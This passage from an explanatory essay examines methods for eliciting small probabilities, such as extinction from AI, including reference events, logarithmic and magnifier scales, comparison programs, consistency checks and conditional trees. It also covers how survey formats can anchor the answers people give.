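| Counted as 1 in 100 billion | 0.18% |
| Counted as exactly zero | 0% |

How the analyst interprets seven people's zeros can therefore more than halve the group's geometric mean. The choice of average matters even more. With zeros excluded, the ordinary mean of the yearly risks was 22 times the geometric mean, a wider gap than that between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

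### Giving experts different lists

Researchers would have to randomly assign experts to different lists of earlier estimates to measure how much the lists affect their answers. The published estimates that Hadshar collected range from 0.0005% to 10%, although their dates and definitions differ. Researchers could therefore show one group mostly low estimates, another mostly high ones, and a third no list, without inventing any numbers. If all three groups had the same median, the argument that earlier estimates anchored the tournament's forecasts would be much weaker.

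If the medians differed, the experts might have anchored on the earlier estimates or reasonably learned from them. To separate these explanations, the researchers could show other groups a number openly described as random. Such a number contains no information about AI, so any shift it caused would be pure anchoring. *ABCD* offers a model for this test. Its experiment on economic expectations used 51 random anchors, from 0% to 100% in steps of two percentage points. Those steps are too coarse for extinction probabilities. However, its experiment on donations spaced the anchors roughly by multiples, and researchers could do the same with probabilities from 1 in a million upwards.

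The best participants would be AI researchers who have never seen an estimate of extinction risk, since people who already know the 5% figure can't forget it for the experiment. The test would also need far more people than the 29 AI experts who answered the tournament's extinction question. If answers varied as much as they did in Grilo's data, reliably detecting a threefold difference would take roughly 200 people per list. The AI Impacts survey would be large enough.

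## Attempts to elicit small probabilities more accurately

Randomly assigning people to different lists or formats would measure how much their answers change, but not whether any format makes the answers better. The Forecasting Research Institute took up that second question after its tournament. In a 2023 plan, Morris and the institute proposed testing top forecasters for consistency, and for accuracy in simulated worlds. A forecaster who overestimates the probability of every rare event by a factor of a thousand would be inaccurate but could still be consistent, because the order of the events and the ratios between their probabilities would be right.

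Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggested that forecasters practise in simulated worlds, such as one climate model in which long-term trends continue and another in which change is exponential. They also recommended logarithmic scoring, which penalises mistakes near zero more heavily than squared-error scoring does. Under logarithmic scoring, reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds nearly a third as much to the expected penalty as reporting 40% when it is 30%. Under squared-error scoring, it adds less than a hundredth as much.

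Pavel Atanasov then led the institute's large experiment on low and middling probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others. He didn't say which, and he didn't yet know if the result would hold up. As of December 2026 there appear to be no published results, so the conditions, the measure of accuracy and the size of any improvement remain unknown. Until results appear, only argument and older studies of other subjects support each method. Open Philanthropy (2025) recommended grants of $10.08 million over three years to the institute, partly for work on the methodological problems of existential risk forecasts.

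### Comparing with known events

Reference events can mark out a probability scale, like the marks on a ruler. The respondent compares the event being estimated with one reference event after another until it falls between two neighbours. Ten reference events give eleven possible positions, and a respondent who always picks the middle event of those remaining needs at most four comparisons.

Karger demonstrated the idea during the interview by asking Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed below 1 in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that lightning rarely kills people nowadays and that dangerous allergies to stings are probably more common, and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. According to Karger, the right answer is around 1 in 50,000.

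In the public survey, the reference events lowered people's estimates, but here the comparison raised one estimate more than fourteenfold. If Rodriguez had only moved the first guess towards the lightning figure, the new answer would have been between 1 in a million and 1 in 300,000. It was well above 1 in 300,000 because Rodriguez knew something about allergies. This illustrates how a comparison is supposed to help, but it isn't evidence that comparisons usually do. It involved one person and one question, and Karger knew the answer and chose a comparison within a factor of six of it. Rodriguez would have learned almost nothing from a comparison with something far rarer, such as winning the Powerball jackpot. Karger said he didn't know whether the exercise would improve forecasts on average.

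The experiments with risk ladders and comparison risks suggest a modest benefit, since comparisons reduced the worst overestimates of rare events but did not remove the effect of the scale. The benefit may be even smaller for extinction caused by AI, because relevant facts are much harder to think of. Most people know a few facts that help them judge whether stings kill more people than lightning does, but few such facts come to mind when the question is whether AI is more likely to end humanity than lightning is to kill a particular person.

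### Choosing the order of magnitude first

Stan Pinsent, who commented on Morris's post, suggested a method that doesn't depend on knowing anything about lightning. Respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Pinsent didn't specify how, but one way is to keep halving the range on a logarithmic scale. A respondent who considers extinction by AI before 2100 unlikely but not absurd might answer like this:

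1. The survey offers seven ranges, from "above 1 in 10" to "below 1 in 1 million". The respondent picks 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which is one step above the middle of the list.
2. The midpoint of that range is 1 in 316. The respondent thinks extinction is likelier than that, which leaves 1 in 100 to 1 in 316.
3. The new midpoint is 1 in 178. The respondent thinks extinction is less likely than that, which leaves 1 in 178 to 1 in 316.
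4. The survey records the midpoint of what remains, 1 in 237, or 0.42%.

Each question is easy, and after three answers the highest and lowest remaining values differ by less than a factor of two. But that precision is misleading if the list influenced the first answer. If the list had continued down to "below 1 in 10 billion", it would have had eleven ranges, and the one just above the middle would have been 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A respondent who chose by position, as laypeople seem to have done with the violence-risk lists, and then answered "likelier" and "less likely" as before, would end up at 1 in 23,700, a hundred times lower than with the original list. The later steps can't correct this because they only divide the range that the first answer selected.

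A survey could reduce the problem by letting people go back and change their first answer, or by starting with an open question, such as how many zeros X should have. It could also randomly assign half the sample to the short list and half to the long one. If the two groups' final answers differed a hundredfold, the third step would not be worth including.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose dropping the researchers' ranges. In their version of the fixed-probabilities framing, forecasters would see a probability, such as 1% or 0.1%, and name the number of deaths from a given cause that matches it. The researchers would still choose which probabilities to show, so a respondent might take 0.1% as the smallest one worth considering.

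*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of oesophageal cancer, one part of which needed about a thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists. The researchers told the specialists that rough estimates would do, because they planned to refine only those that most influenced the model's results. The specialists produced 150 to 200 probabilities an hour and felt comfortable with the method. This doesn't show that their estimates were accurate, but the same approach could save effort in a long argument about AI risk, where a few uncertain steps may determine most of the answer.

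### Stretching the bottom of the scale

On an ordinary ten-centimetre line from 0 to 100%, the mark for 1% is one millimetre from the zero end, and 0.01% is a hundredth of a millimetre from it. A logarithmic line gives every factor of ten the same amount of space, which would be 1.25 centimetres on a line of the same length running from certainty to 1 in 100 million. A logarithmic line never reaches zero, so people who think an event is impossible need a separate box.

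Woloshin et al. (2000), in *A new scale for assessing perceptions of chance*, tested the magnifier scale, an ordinary line with a magnifying glass drawn over the lowest part so that the stretch from 0 to 1% is large enough to mark. They compared it with three other scales and surveyed people again about two weeks later. When people estimated their chance of having sextuplets, the median was 1 in 100 on the ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. Their estimates for likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, were the same on both scales.

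The magnifier scale produced this thousandfold drop by giving people more room near zero, without switching to the 1-in-X format. Woloshin et al. also tested that format and found that it performed poorly and that people had great difficulty using it. This is a reason for caution about the public's disputed extinction estimate of 1 in 30 million, although respondents in that survey had reference events to help them.

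The magnifier scale was otherwise about as valid, reliable and easy to use as the ordinary line. It may also steer people toward low answers, since a large section for chances below 1% suggests that many answers belong there. The stable answers about colds show that it doesn't lower every estimate, but everyone knows that colds are common. A harder test would use events that a reasonable person could place on either side of 1%, such as extinction by AI. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (2005) describes the scale's purpose as reducing elevated perceptions of unlikely health events. That aim is sensible when people give themselves a 1 in 100 chance of sextuplets, but people disagree about whether the usual estimates for AI catastrophe are too high.

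Respondents could also answer directly with a score on Ritchie's logarithmic scale, which lets them combine independent events by adding scores instead of multiplying probabilities. A birthday tomorrow scores 2.6 and being struck by lightning this year scores 5.4, so both happening scores 8.0, about the same as winning the Powerball jackpot in 2005. But the scale is unfamiliar, and someone who writes 4 instead of 5 has raised their estimate tenfold.

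The layout of a scale can cause errors too. Van der Gaag and colleagues first asked their specialists to mark several probabilities on one line, and the specialists tended to space the marks in a visually pleasing way. On a logarithmic line, spacing the marks evenly would make the estimates for AI, nuclear war and asteroids differ by similar factors, whatever people believed. The researchers switched to a separate line for each question and added words next to the numbers. The words caused a smaller problem, because the new scale put "improbable" at about 15% but the specialists read it as 5% or less. Oncologists use that word with patients to mean "almost impossible".

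### Asking which of two numbers is closer

People are often better at comparing things than at measuring them. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, built a program on this principle. Someone other than the respondent sets a very wide starting range. The program picks two random values from it, and the respondent says which is closer to the truth and how sure they are, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain). If they are certain that 100 is closer than 200, the program rules out everything above 150. If they choose 200 with 70% confidence, it records a best guess of 170, 70% of the way from 100 to 200. After ten rounds, it averages the best guesses that still fall within the possible range.

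In the first experiment, 31 students estimated the number of circles on a screen, which varied between 100 and 300. They used this program and three methods that asked for a range directly.

| | Three direct methods | More-or-less program |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true number | under 30% | about 85% |
| Average width of the range | 72 to 84 | 264 |
| Correlation between best guess and true number | −0.10 to 0.06 | 0.64 |

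The first pair of numbers the students saw had no detectable effect on their final estimates, which suggests that no single early number served as an anchor. Welsh and Begg report that the program also did better than asking directly, both on factual questions and on forecasts of prices and weather.

The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the correct answers were bound to fall inside the ranges. The starting range was 0 to 400, and any range of 264 within it includes every number from 136 to 264. The correlation of 0.64 is more convincing, because a student couldn't achieve it without some idea of how many circles there were. Welsh and Begg acknowledge that the students looked at the circles for longer when they used the program, which could also have made the best guesses more accurate.

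Just asking for a range first seems to achieve much less. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found no significant difference in eight of nine tests between giving a best judgement before a range and giving it after.

The program would need changes before anyone used it to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. If it drew pairs evenly from 0 to 100%, both numbers in the first pair would be above 1% about 98% of the time. Since each best guess lies between the two numbers shown, someone who thought the risk was tiny but wasn't fully certain would get a best guess far too high. For example, choosing 2% over 10% with 90% confidence counts as a best guess of 2.8%.

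Drawing the pairs from a logarithmic scale would solve this but create another problem. If a respondent has no opinion and answers every question with 50% confidence, the program records the midpoint of each pair, and the average of many midpoints is close to the middle of the starting range. That middle is 50% on the ordinary scale, but 1 in 10,000 on a logarithmic scale from certainty to 1 in 100 million. Using many comparisons dilutes the effect of any one number, but the starting range can still determine the answer of a respondent with no opinion.

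### Showing people what their answers imply

A consistency check shows respondents a consequence of their answers and lets them revise. Pinsent's example was a person who puts the risk of extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%. The survey would show this person that their answers make natural pandemics responsible for 80% of the biological risk. Most people who worry about engineered viruses would want to change one of the numbers.

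The tournament's medians allow a similar check for AI. The superforecasters gave 2% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period and 0.38% for extinction. A respondent who gave both answers could be told, "You think about one in five of these catastrophes would end in extinction." For the AI experts, with 12% and 3%, it would be one in four. Grilo, in a comment on Morris's post, suspected that forecasters don't grasp how much the two outcomes differ. The tournament counted extinction as a population below 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%, and he guessed that many people were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. He proposed asking about several levels in between, and expected this to produce much lower extinction estimates.

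Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want to check whether estimates are consistent across time and place. For instance, a person shouldn't give war in the next three years a lower probability than war in any one of those years. They argue that such checks are especially valuable for extreme events, where researchers have few outcomes to measure accuracy against and even careful people can be erratic.

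Passing a check is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The medians from both rounds of the public survey would pass, because in each round the median for AI was lower than the median for all causes together, even though the two rounds were almost six orders of magnitude apart. Only a check that compared the rounds could expose the problem, and it couldn't show which round to believe. A check's wording can also bias the answers. If a survey shows "so you expect 160 million deaths" after an answer of 2%, but shows nothing after an answer of 1 in 30 million, it encourages people to revise only downward.

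Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose conditional trees, which break an unlikely event into steps with more manageable probabilities. A forecaster might give a 75% chance that very advanced AI exists by 2100, a 10% chance that people then lose control of it and a 5% chance that this leads to extinction. The product is 0.375%, and the forecaster never had to estimate a probability below 1%. Other people can also see which step they disagree with.

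However, the number of steps affects the result. A person who gives a vague 50% at every step reaches 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six. Someone who is reluctant to go below 5% at any step can't get below 1 in 8,000 with three steps, but can reach 1 in 64 million with six. A researcher who wants low estimates could get them by splitting the argument into more steps.

### Aids that are also anchors

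All these methods show respondents extra material that might influence their answers. Karger's idea of testing reference events on risks with a known rate could separate learning from anchoring. With bee stings, for example, one group would see only events rarer than 1 in 50,000 and another only more common ones. If the events inform people, both groups should move towards 1 in 50,000. If the events work as anchors, the groups should move apart. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, so researchers couldn't check whether answers there become more accurate, but they could still see whether answers follow the list.

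Even a method that passes may not help people estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Karger sees a parallel between the two tasks, because Rodriguez knew neither the risk from lightning nor the risk from AI before the exercise. But he accepts that they differ in an important way, since last year's lightning deaths help predict next year's and extinction by AI has no such record. He suggests building up gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person in 50 years' time. The old death rate is still relevant to that question, but less so, because technology may change the risk. If a method kept its advantage as the record became less useful, there would be more reason to trust it where no record exists.

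Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) consider it unclear how much the methods of superforecasting research can improve estimates of rare events with huge consequences. They explain that the research aimed to improve the judgements of intelligence analysts, so it needed questions with quick answers. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more from its tournament's questions about 2030, including whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction. Such a difference wouldn't show that the better forecasters' extinction estimates were correct.

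Simulated worlds can supply the missing outcomes, because a researcher can run a model thousands of times and count the disasters. But a forecaster who learns to judge a one-in-a-thousand disaster in a simulation may not be able to apply that skill to the real world. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer training even between problems that differ only on the surface. The same doubt applies to Pinsent's idea of giving more weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities well, because they may be good only with the kind of small probability that researchers can test.

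### Treating the format as a source of uncertainty

If no format is clearly best, a survey can use several and report how much they disagree. Karger recommends that anyone who puts extinction forecasts into a model should add some uncertainty, because the numbers may reflect the way of asking as well as people's beliefs. Random assignment would show how much to add. Suppose that four random groups of AI researchers gave these medians for extinction by 2100:

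| Format | Invented median |
|---|---|
| Percent | 3% |
| Order of magnitude first | 0.4% |
| Magnifier scale | 0.3% |
| 1 in X, with rare reference events | 1 in 100,000 |

The survey could then report a range of estimates, from 1 in 100,000 to 3% depending on the format. Combining the four estimates into one number would hide the choice of how to average them. Their arithmetic mean is 0.93%, most of it due to the percent format, while their geometric mean is 0.14%.

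Reporting the range would also protect the results from people with an agenda. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock discuss the temptation to exaggerate forecasts if policymakers ignore any risk below, say, 1%. They would rather educate the policymakers than distort the forecasts, since distortion would destroy the forecasters' credibility. The choice of format can distort the numbers without anyone lying, but cherry-picking a format is harder when all four results are in the same table.

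Decision-makers could use the range of estimates across answer formats as Karger suggests they use the gap between experts and superforecasters. His example is Matt Clancy's study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, whose results depended heavily on which group's forecasts Clancy used. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 3% and 1 in 100,000, the format doesn't matter for that decision, but if it looks worthwhile only at 3%, decision-makers should know that their case depends on the answer format.

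The range would not be a confidence interval, because its width would depend on which formats researchers chose to include. Adding an unusual format would widen it, and using four similar ones would make it deceptively narrow. Answers in every format could also share an error, for example if they were all influenced by the 5% figure that many AI researchers have already read about. A survey should therefore publish the median for each format, along with the exact lists and examples that respondents saw.
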